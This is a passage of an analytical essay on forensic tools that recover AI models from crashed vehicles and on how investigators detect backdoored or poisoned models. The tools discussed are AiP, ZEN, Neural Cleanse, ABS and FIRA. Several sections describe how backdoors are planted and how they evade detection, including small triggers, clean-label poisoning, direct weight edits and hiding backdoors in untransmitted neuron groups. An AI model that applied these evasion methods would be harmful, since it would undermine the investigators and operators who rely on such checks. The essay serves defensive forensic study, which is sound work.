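According to the paper, AiP needs a separate module for each framework, and each additional version required three to five more definitions of how the framework arranges its data. The newest version tested dates from 2022. Georgia Tech goes further than the paper when it says that AiP needs no specific knowledge of the model's framework or version.

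### Recovering the code as well

Weights are not enough if the developers wrote their own layers, because the numbers do not show what calculation to perform with them. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, in *Achieving Zen* (2026), therefore recover the code too, with a tool called ZEN. It builds two representations of a model:

- The mathematical representation consists of the layers, their connections and their weights. ZEN obtains it with existing tools such as AiP.
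- The programmatic representation consists of the functions, classes and data structures that carry out the layers' calculations. Python keeps a compiled form of each loaded function in memory, and ZEN selects the functions that the model's layers use.

The model also depends on supporting software that ZEN cannot fully reconstruct from memory. Developers often start from a published model, so ZEN compares both representations with a library of published models and picks the most similar one as the base. An investigator can install the base model with all its supporting software. ZEN then applies patches that overwrite the functions the developers changed and insert the ones they added.

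In the worked example, an investigator checks a drone before it is widely deployed, so there is no crash. The drone's program contained 59,054 functions, and ZEN identified 342 of them as part of the model, which had 230 tensors, 34 layers and 9.3 million weights. Its closest match was the object detector YOLOv5, with a similarity of 0.82 for the mathematical representation, 0.98 for the code and 0.94 overall. ZEN found nine added classes, eight added functions and three changed ones. With the patches in place, the detector's mean average precision was 0.413 out of 1, the same as before recovery.

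These figures are identical to those for YOLOv5-HIC, a published variant that Oygenblik and colleagues ran on a workstation. The example therefore shows that ZEN can recover a model of the kind a drone might use, but not that anyone can extract one from a drone's hardware. The researchers also altered images to mislead the recovered model and succeeded 82.3% of the time. Most undefended image models are vulnerable to such attacks, so this result does not show whether someone had planted a backdoor.

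ZEN was tested on 21 models, seven published and 14 customised, including language models such as Llama 3. It matched every customised model to the right base, even one in which 83.3% of the functions differed, and all 21 recovered models ran about as well as the originals. Without the custom code, 13 of the 14 customised models would not run. However, the library contained the base of every customised model, so the test does not show how ZEN would handle a manufacturer's own design.

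The list of patches could itself be evidence, because it might include an attacker's code. But an investigator would have to find that code among ordinary engineering changes, and one customised detector, YOLOv8-SPD, had 406 changed or added functions.

### Neural Cleanse

Once the model runs in a laboratory, an investigator can apply backdoor tests that need access to its weights. Oygenblik and colleagues list Neural Cleanse and ABS, two well-known tests from 2019, among those that ZEN makes possible, but they ran neither on the drone's model.

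A backdoor works as a shortcut. Making a clean model read every road sign as a speed limit takes a large change to the image, but a small sticker is enough if someone has trained the model to respond to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such shortcuts. For each label *t* that the model can assign, the test looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign *t* to all the sample images. Call the size of that pattern *δ*(*t*). If an attacker planted a trigger of size |*T*| for label *t*, then

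*δ*(*t*) ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δ*(*i*) for every clean label *i*

The first inequality holds because the trigger is itself a pattern that works. The second assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its pattern is abnormally small compared with the others. Suppose the median pattern covers 64 pixels, the usual spread around the median is 13 pixels, and one label's pattern covers only 16 pixels. That label scores (64 − 16) / 13 = 3.7, which is above the threshold of 2. The pattern also gives the investigator an idea of what to look for at the crash site.

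In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models that AiP had recovered. They had poisoned 24 of the models so that a trigger would make them classify a sign as a speed-limit sign. The table shows how often each trigger worked and the Neural Cleanse results.

| Trigger | How often it worked | Backdoored label found | Wrong label also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
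| Patch | 98–100% | 6 of 6 models | 1 model |
| Watermark | 79–91% | 6 of 6 | 2 models |
| Single pixel | 1–70% | 6 of 6 | 1 model |
| Pattern | 4–13% | 6 of 6 | None |

Neural Cleanse, which needs the model's weights, took about an hour and a half per model. AEVA, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, took 41 to 58 hours and found none of the backdoors. These results are a strong reason to recover the weights.

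The researchers dismissed the four wrong labels because their patterns were larger than the speed limit's, but the researchers already knew the right answer. Neural Cleanse flagged nothing in eight clean models, but eight is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, especially as they all came from the same two network designs.

### Where Neural Cleanse fails

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports much lower detection rates when the trigger was varied. On one network, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. If the model receives images cropped to the sign, a 15 cm square sticker on a 60 cm square sign would cover just over 6% of the image, so an ordinary sticker could escape detection.

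Neural Cleanse also works better with more sample images. In another comparison with 6% triggers, it found about 67% of backdoors with 50,000 images but only 20% with ten. It hardly worked when the trigger was a photo filter that changed the colours of the whole image, because no fixed pattern of pixels corresponds to such a filter.

The search result also depends on its random starting point. For one backdoored model, the search produced the real trigger in 60% of runs and a shape resembling an aeroplane wing in the other 40%. An investigator should therefore repeat the test from several starting points. The wing also shows that the search can produce a pattern from what the model legitimately learned about aeroplanes, without any attack.

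The method needs several labels to compare, most of them clean. The drone model in Huang and colleagues' simulations had only two, because it classified the view as safe or blocked. With two labels, both pattern sizes are equally far from their median, so neither can stand out. An investigator could instead compare each label's pattern size with the size found for the same model before the flight. Models that output a distance, such as OpenPilot's, have no labels to test.

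### Stimulating neurons with ABS

Liu and colleagues designed ABS to overcome some of these weaknesses by testing the network's neurons, which are units that each output a number. ABS varies the output of one neuron at a time while the network processes an ordinary image. It looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of one label whatever the image shows.

Such a neuron is only suspect, since a harmless neuron that detects wings may also raise the score for "aeroplane". ABS then searches for a trigger that activates the neuron. It flags the model as backdoored only if adding this trigger to images of other things consistently makes the model assign them the suspect label.

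Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. It detected over 90% of backdoors in most groups of tests with just one sample image per label, and it could handle simple filter triggers. They also scanned 30 models that others had published online and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor and that one trigger works on almost any image. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the backdoor over several neurons or requiring a combination of triggers. For more complex triggers, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, adds a method that tries to separate the triggers' features from natural ones.

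Attackers can also plant backdoors without poisoning. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), did this by editing a model's weights directly, which let them evade many defences. A negative result from either test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Capturing memory after a crash

Recovery depends on getting a memory image, which is much harder after a crash than in the experiments. Oygenblik and colleagues copied the memory of a working desktop computer 10 to 120 seconds after testing the model. In a crashed vehicle, the memory chips have to survive and keep their power, because ordinary memory loses its contents within seconds to minutes of a power cut. A drone that ejects its battery on impact will probably lose its model before anyone reaches it. At Key Largo, the police could store the Tesla's computers for five years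 because the crash data was in permanent storage. Anything only in memory would have been lost when the computers were disconnected.

The advice to leave a crashed vehicle's computer off applies only if it is already off. If it is still running, switching it off erases the memory. The investigator should disconnect it from the network, to prevent a software update, and copy the memory before cutting the power. This is more urgent if the model learns during operation, because it may keep learning from images of the crash scene.

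The investigator also needs a way to copy both memories. The researchers copied the GPU's memory with a debugging feature that stops the program and writes out its data, but a production vehicle may not have this feature. Some computers encrypt their memory in hardware or keep the model in a protected area that other software cannot read. AiP and ZEN can't get past such protection, although AiP would work if someone obtained the decrypted contents another way.

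Both tools also rely on common frameworks running in Python. The PX4 autopilot is written mainly in C++, and a manufacturer may compile its model so that the vehicle doesn't need Python. Oygenblik and colleagues expect ZEN's approach to carry over to C and C++ with more engineering, but they have not shown this. AiP and ZEN come largely from the same group at Georgia Tech, so independent tests on real vehicle computers would be valuable.

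Regularly saving the model's weights to permanent storage avoids much of this difficulty. At four bytes per weight, each copy of the drone model in ZEN's example would take up about 37 megabytes. If the drone is missing, the investigator has neither its memory nor its storage and must rely on what it transmitted.

### Linking a backdoor to the crash

Georgia Tech describes AiP as a tool to discover where the fatal error occurred, but AiP only recovers the model. Even a backdoor test only shows that the model has a weakness. To show that the backdoor caused the crash, an investigator has to establish that

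- the trigger was in the camera's view
- the recovered model makes the error on that view, but not when the trigger is removed
- the error led to the fatal command, which requires logs from the rest of the software.

*AI Psychiatry* describes a hypothetical court case in which a car misreads a traffic sign and crashes, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger from the car's recovered model. The investigator finds a sign near the crash site with a matching sticker, photographs it, and shows that the model misreads the photograph. This is much better evidence than the backdoor alone, but a photograph taken days later differs from the car camera's view in distance, angle and light, so the original frame would be more convincing.

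According to the imagined testimony, the car will misbehave 98.1% of the time when the trigger is on a sign. In the paper's results, however, 98.1% is one model's accuracy on ordinary images, and the trigger's success rate for that model is 98.7%. The difference is small, but an expert witness who confused the two figures could lose credibility.

The trigger's success rate matters because a model also makes ordinary mistakes. The model whose trigger worked 98.7% of the time misread only 1.9% of ordinary images, so if it misreads a sign with the trigger on it, the trigger is very likely the reason. Neural Cleanse also flagged a model whose trigger worked 3.6% of the time and which misread 4.6% of ordinary images. If that model misreads a sign with the trigger on it, the error could easily be an ordinary one.

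If the backdoor caused the crash, comparing the recovered model with the manufacturer's stored copy can show when the backdoor appeared.

| Stored copy | Recovered model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor found | Same backdoor found | It was there before delivery, and other vehicles with this model have it too |
| Nothing found | Backdoor found | The model acquired it after delivery, through learning or tampering |
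| Backdoor found | Nothing found | Later learning or an update removed it, or the test missed it |

In the second case, the investigator would need the vehicle's collected training data or a series of saved weights to distinguish learning from tampering. A gradual change in the weights would suggest learning, while a sudden one could mean that someone replaced the model. A gradually learned false association would not prove an attack, because a model can also learn one from ordinary data.

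## Investigating a lost drone whose model was poisoned in flight

When a drone goes down in enemy territory, investigators have only the data it sent by radio. Huang and colleagues designed FIRA for this situation. During the flight, FIRA sends part of the drone's learned model to the ground station so that investigators can later rebuild the model and scan it for a backdoor.

### The marked tanks

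The main example is a military drone that follows enemy tanks. Its model keeps learning from the camera during the mission. Once the model has found a tank, the software uses the model's own classifications to label new frames and updates the weights after every 32 frames.

The enemy marks its tanks, and the model comes to rely on the marking. When the enemy removes the marking from a tank, the model no longer recognises it. The drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to capture or shoot down. The telemetry contains no sign of a mechanical fault, and the ground station's copy of the model dates from before take-off, so it never learned the false association.

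In this story the model makes errors when the marking is missing, whereas an ordinary backdoor causes errors when a trigger is present. The same learning could also produce an ordinary backdoor, because a model that equates the marking with a tank may classify a marked lorry as a tank.

The test results fit the second error better than the first. In the target-following mission, the marking misled the fully poisoned model 96% of the time, but the model still classified every clean test image correctly. Those images presumably included unmarked tanks, in which case the model should not have lost the tank in the story. The results therefore show that the model learned a false association, but they are weaker evidence that this association made the drone lose its target.

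### Why a secure link does not help

The attack works even though FIRA assumes a secure link between the drone and the ground station. The camera accurately records a real tank with a real marking, and the harm occurs when the model learns from the picture, so the enemy doesn't need to forge a command or alter a message.

The link still matters to the investigation because attackers who could forge the model updates that FIRA sends could make a clean model look poisoned or a poisoned one look clean. A DFRWS workshop in July 2026 covered simulated attacks on MAVLink that hampered investigators as well as the drone. Message signing would protect the evidence even though it cannot prevent the poisoning.

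Jamming is harder to deal with, and Huang and colleagues exclude it. They expect FIRA to tolerate some lost packets, because losing part of a model update is like having less bandwidth. But losing too many messages between modules can break the chain of events that investigators need to reconstruct. An enemy who jams the radio during the last minute of flight could remove the most useful evidence.

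### Filtering the data that a drone learns from

Software could try to remove suspicious frames before the model learns from them, but this can fail badly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned examples to its training data, despite attempts to remove the poison with five kinds of anomaly detector.

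One of these detectors removed examples that were far from their five nearest neighbours. Six nearly identical poisoned examples can get past it, because each has five close neighbours. Other detectors measured how far an example was from the average of its class, so the researchers calculated positions for the poisoned examples just within the limit. Older attacks that ignored the detectors all failed.

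The spam filter was a simple linear model, and the attacker knew its training data, its training procedure and the test it would face. The attack also aimed to increase errors in general, not to plant a backdoor. The 24% is therefore weak evidence about a drone, but the reason for the failure still applies, since individual poisoned examples do not have to look unusual.

Poisoning attacks do not need wrong labels. In Huang and colleagues' obstacle-avoidance mission, the distance sensor correctly labelled the marked objects below the flight path "safe", so a search for wrong labels would find nothing. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses correct labels and physical objects to plant backdoors in models that recognise faces or animals. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that physical triggers violate the assumptions of most existing defences. The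 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective when the poisoned examples look statistically normal.

Filters can work well under other conditions. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that monitor how a network learns, because it often learns poisoned examples unusually early. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested filtering on a large collection of captioned images. Removing the most suspicious 1% was enough to counter a patch trigger, and removing 10% hardly affected the model's normal performance. However, the researchers could examine the whole collection and then train a new model from scratch, while a drone that learns from 32 frames at a time can do neither in flight.

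### Limiting what the model can learn

An attacker who can see how the model responds can also adjust the poison as the model learns. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives upper limits on the damage from such attacks, but only for linear classifiers and programs that estimate an average.

The second case shows what protection costs. A program updates its estimate *θ* with each new value *z*:

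*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *η* × (*z* − *θ*(old)) − *η* × *σ* × *θ*(old)

The step size is *η*, and the last term pulls the estimate towards zero with strength *σ*, which limits the influence of the data. Suppose the true average is 2 and an attacker replaces 5% of the values with 12. Without the pull, the estimate settles around 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.5. With *σ* = 0.25, every long-run estimate is divided by 1.25. The attacker's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the estimate without an attack also falls from 2 to 1.6, because stronger protection makes the program learn less from genuine data too.

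For image models, the choice of learning method can matter more than the filter. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models that adapted to degraded photographs without human labels. The attackers could submit their own images but not see the current weights or other users' images. The error rates in the table are highest when the attackers spread their images evenly over time.

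| Learning method | Error without attack | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No learning during operation | 44% | – |
| TENT, simple self-training | 20% | 74% |
| CoTTA, with averaged weights | 16% | 18% |
| ROID, with averaged weights | 16% | 19% |

Su and colleagues conclude that such models are more robust than earlier studies suggested. An operator might not want to switch learning off, because the model without it made more than twice as many errors (first row).

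Averaging helps because it limits how far any one batch can move the model's weights. If each batch moves the averaged weights 1% of the way towards the newly trained ones, 20 poisoned batches in a row move them 18% of the way. But 300 batches move them 95% of the way, so a sustained attack may still succeed. At 20 frames a second, 300 batches of 32 frames take only eight minutes.

Those tests also measured general errors, which a backdoor need not cause. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that gives a clean model backdoor-like behaviour during operation and leaves its other outputs almost normal. A learned detector that keeps adapting has the same weakness. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a network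 intrusion detector classify attack traffic with a particular timing as harmless.

### How FIRA traces a crash to the model

FIRA works in four steps:

1. Before the flight, it builds a causal graph of the software. It analyses the compiled autopilot to find which modules exchange messages, so it doesn't need the source code. It then adds the learned model to the graph as groups of neurons, where each group consists of the weights of one image filter. Test images show which groups contribute most to each output category.
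2. During the flight, the drone sends selected module messages and the current weights of the most influential groups.
3. After the crash, FIRA looks for an abnormal change in motor power and traces it back through the graph. It checks which connected modules sent messages shortly before the change, then which modules sent messages to those, until it reaches a sensor.
4. If the model is on that path, FIRA copies the last weights received into the ground station's model. It then scans the rebuilt model with the backdoor test ABS.

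In tests, the graphs from the first step were 80 to 90% similar to ones the researchers made by hand, and they contained every path needed to explain the 48 simulated crashes.

In the third step, FIRA ignores any path on which it finds no message in the relevant period, but the drone may not have sent that message. FIRA could therefore overlook a component that reports rarely. The trace also has to start from an abnormal motor reading, and a drone that hovers until someone captures it may not produce one.

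### Choosing what to send

The long-range radios that Huang and colleagues consider carry 0.25 to 5 megabits a second. In their example, one layer of the model has 960 neuron groups with 1,440 weights each, or 5.5 megabytes. They calculate that sending 17 such layers every second would take about 15 times the available bandwidth. They seem to have confused megabytes with megabits, because 17 layers come to about 750 megabits, which is 150 times what the fastest of these radios can send in a second. By either figure, the drone can send only some of this data.

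For module messages, FIRA first assigns each module a weight according to its number of connections. The busiest module, which handles MAVLink messages, has 92. The commander module, with 20, gets a weight of 20/92 = 0.217, and the battery module, with two, gets 0.022. FIRA then calculates how long to wait between transmissions:

*T* = (*B* × *T*(base)) / (*w* × (1 + Δ*D*))

*B* is the bandwidth, *T*(base) is the module's usual interval, *w* is its weight and Δ*D* measures how fast its readings are changing. A well-connected module with changing readings gets a short interval, as intended. But the interval also grows with bandwidth, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues want. If the commander module normally reports every 0.1 seconds and its readings are steady, the formula gives an interval of 0.12 seconds at 0.25 megabits a second and 2.3 seconds at 5 megabits a second.

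A second formula in the paper treats *T* as a frequency instead of an interval. That reading would correct the effect of bandwidth, but the most important modules would then report least often. Moving *B* to the denominator would give the behaviour the researchers describe. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but an engineer who followed it would build a recorder whose modules reported less often as the link improved.

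The number of connections is also a questionable measure of importance. A drained battery can bring down a drone, and investigators have to rule it out, yet the battery module gets one of the lowest weights. Changes in its readings raise its priority, but only after the trouble has started.

### Results from 48 simulated crashes

Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on two versions each of PX4 and ArduPilot, across four missions and three bandwidths. They count 46 of the 48 crashes, or 95.8%, as correctly attributed to the poisoned model.

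The table shows how often the backdoor worked in the rebuilt models and in models with all 960 groups sent. These rates come from one version of PX4.

| Mission | Crashes attributed | Groups sent | Backdoor rate, rebuilt model | Backdoor rate, all groups sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 12 of 12 | 70–140 | 16–22% | 61% |
| Navigation | 12 of 12 | 72–150 | 14–19% | 56% |
| Target following | 11 of 12 | 70–140 | 11–19% | 96% |
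| Landing | 11 of 12 | 140–320 | 14–24% | 82% |

In three missions, about 70 groups were enough to reveal the poisoning on every platform. Landing was harder because the model had ten output categories and the attack poisoned many of them. FIRA found 55% of the poisoned categories and did not find all of them in any of the 12 landing cases. In one case it found two poisoned categories but missed the one that caused the crash, which Huang and colleagues fairly count as a failure.

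The other failure is stranger, because FIRA detected the poisoned target-following model on one platform at 0.1 and 0.3 megabits a second but not at 0.2. Huang and colleagues explain that the extra groups sent at 0.2 behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the top 70. But the drone also sent those groups at 0.3, where the scan succeeded, and the scan succeeded at 0.2 on the other three platforms. The result may have been close to the scan's threshold, in which case a small difference between runs could change it.

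The transfer time is unclear too. Huang and colleagues report an average of 1.8 seconds for 70 groups at 0.1 megabits a second. By their figures, 70 groups contain about 100,000 four-byte weights, or 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send at that rate. The difference matters in a sudden crash, because the last complete update could predate the learning that caused the error.

Two descriptions of the same target-following crash also disagree. One gives 413 modules, 131 of them active, and 70 neuron groups, while the other gives 400 modules, 118 of them active, and 50 neuron groups. These discrepancies do not overturn the main result, but a lawyer would ask about them in court.

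### A weaker copy of the backdoor

The rebuilt model mixes new and old weights, so its backdoor is much weaker than the drone's. For target following at the lowest bandwidth, the marking misled the rebuilt model 11% of the time, compared with 96% when all groups were sent. The scan could still find the backdoor, but a replay would not be convincing, because the rebuilt model would probably give the right answer for a marked object even if the drone's model had been wrong.

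Investigators would not have the original picture to show the model, because FIRA does not transmit camera images, which Huang and colleagues present as a privacy advantage. Investigators can establish that the model was vulnerable to a certain pattern and that its command preceded the crash, but not that the pattern was in view.

FIRA may also miss changes in important neuron groups, because it ranks the groups before take-off and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, others may become influential as the model learns. An attacker who knew the ranking might try to keep the backdoor in groups that the drone doesn't send.

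Some attacks already control where and how a backdoor develops. One of the test attacks in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) plants the backdoor in a model's most stable neurons so that later learning doesn't erase it. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) describes an attack that makes important weights change much as they would in normal learning. Neither attack targets FIRA, but both suggest that investigators can't rely on poisoned weights changing in an obvious way.

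Sending the whole layer occasionally might help. By Huang and colleagues' figures, sending all 960 groups would take 44 seconds at 1 megabit a second and a little over seven minutes at 0.1 megabits a second. A complete copy would be older than a partial one but would preserve more of the backdoor, so a drone on a long mission could send both.

### No crashes from other causes

All 48 crashes involved a poisoned model, so a program that always reported poisoning would have scored 100%. FIRA's 95.8% therefore does not show how often it would report poisoning when the model was clean. The 48 crashes also came from 16 combinations of platform and mission, each tested at three bandwidths, so they are not independent.

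The researchers rebuilt models from before the poisoning. The marking misled these clean models at most 3% of the time, compared with 11 to 24% for the poisoned ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested with a marking they already knew. They do not report whether ABS, which has to search for an unknown pattern, wrongly flagged any of the clean models.

The published software does not settle the question. It includes a comparison in which a clean landing model receives clean updates (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026, *USENIX Security '26 Artifact Appendix*), but this measures accuracy on clean and marked images, not false accusations. The package covers only the landing model and contains no data from real accidents.

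Georgia Tech's June 2026 news release, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, states that in tests FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues". The FIRA paper does not support this, because it reports no crash caused by weather or a broken part. Oygenblik (2025), in *FIRA Accepted to USENIX 2026*, calls the 48 cases "real-world scenarios", although all of them took place in a simulator.

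Huang and colleagues recognise that investigators have to rule out such causes. But the check they describe is to rebuild the model and scan it, which does not test for wind. Suppose a gust brings down a drone whose model has a backdoor that attackers have not yet used. The model was sending commands throughout the flight, so it will probably appear on the path to the motors, and the scan may find the backdoor. FIRA could then wrongly attribute the crash to the model.

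A better evaluation would include crashes of drones with poisoned models and drones with clean ones, with some crashes in each group caused by the model's own error and others by something else. To show with 95% confidence that FIRA wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean models as poisoned, the evaluation would need about 59 independent clean cases with no false positives.

Even a correct scan may not prove that anyone attacked the drone. If every tank in an army carries the same emblem, a model could learn to rely on it without the enemy intending this. Investigators would need other evidence, such as signs that the enemy had added the emblem for the drone to see and later removed it.

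### Whether preventive defences can explain a crash

The lost drone strongly supports Huang and colleagues' claim that input sanitisation and connectivity-based defences "fundamentally cannot provide post-mortem analysis". Its messages were genuine, its sensors were accurate and it flew as commanded, so a message check and a physics-based check would both have found nothing wrong, and neither preserves the weights the model had learned.

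A defence's records are likely to be least informative about the attacks that succeed, because if a drone crashes despite the defence, the defence probably missed the decisive event or failed to stop it. If the defence ran only on the drone, its records may also have been lost with the drone.

A defence's records can serve as evidence even if the defence was designed only to prevent attacks. MAYDAY and RVPlayer already use flight data that a drone's ordinary software produces, and a drone can store or send a defence's data in the same way. FIRA needs a secure link to deliver trustworthy evidence, so it depends on one of the kinds of defence it is meant to complement.

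The table shows how each kind of record could help with the six questions after a crash, assuming that it reached the ground unaltered.

| Question | Sensor alarms and residuals | Original camera frames | Signed message log | FIRA's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened physically? | When readings and predicted motion diverged | What was in view | Reported position and speed | Timeline, with gaps |
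| Which component issued the fatal command? | Can make a sensor or motor fault less likely | No answer alone | Whether the operator sent it | Likely path through the modules |
| Did the model err? | No answer | Yes, if investigators also have its output | No, unless it includes the output and the frame | Shows a weakness, not the error itself |
| Did someone cause the error? | May suggest sensor spoofing | May show a suspicious marking | May reveal forged commands | May find a backdoor, but not who caused it |
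| When and how did it happen? | Start of a sensor fault | When a marking first appeared | Order of commands and updates | Between which updates a backdoor appeared, if each is scanned |
| Which other machines share the fault? | No answer alone | Can test other drones' models on the same frames | Which drones received the same update, if logged | Whether the pre-flight model already had the backdoor |

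No column is enough on its own. Camera frames are the most useful addition to FIRA, since they could show whether the marking was in view. Investigators could also check the model's answer against the frames and see that it was wrong, but without the model's weights they might not find out why.

The claim is therefore right about the two works that Huang and colleagues cite, because neither Alzahrani's sensor checks nor Challita and colleagues' network defences examine why a learned controller made a decision. But "fundamentally" is too strong, because investigators can use stored alarms, original inputs and signed logs to answer some of the questions and narrow down others.

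For a lost drone, the practical limit is how much data its radio can transmit. The assumptions in the table are five residuals recorded ten times a second, at four bytes per value, and a compressed image of 15 kilobytes.

| Data | Time to send at 0.1 Mb/s | Time to send at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of residuals | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| One small camera image | 1.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
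| 70 neuron groups | 32 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| All 960 neuron groups | 7.4 minutes | 44 seconds |

A drone could therefore send its residuals continuously, using less than 2% of even the slower link. One small image every 30 seconds would take another 4%. Investigators could not reconstruct everything the model learned from so few images, but they could see when a large marking appeared on the tanks and when it was gone.
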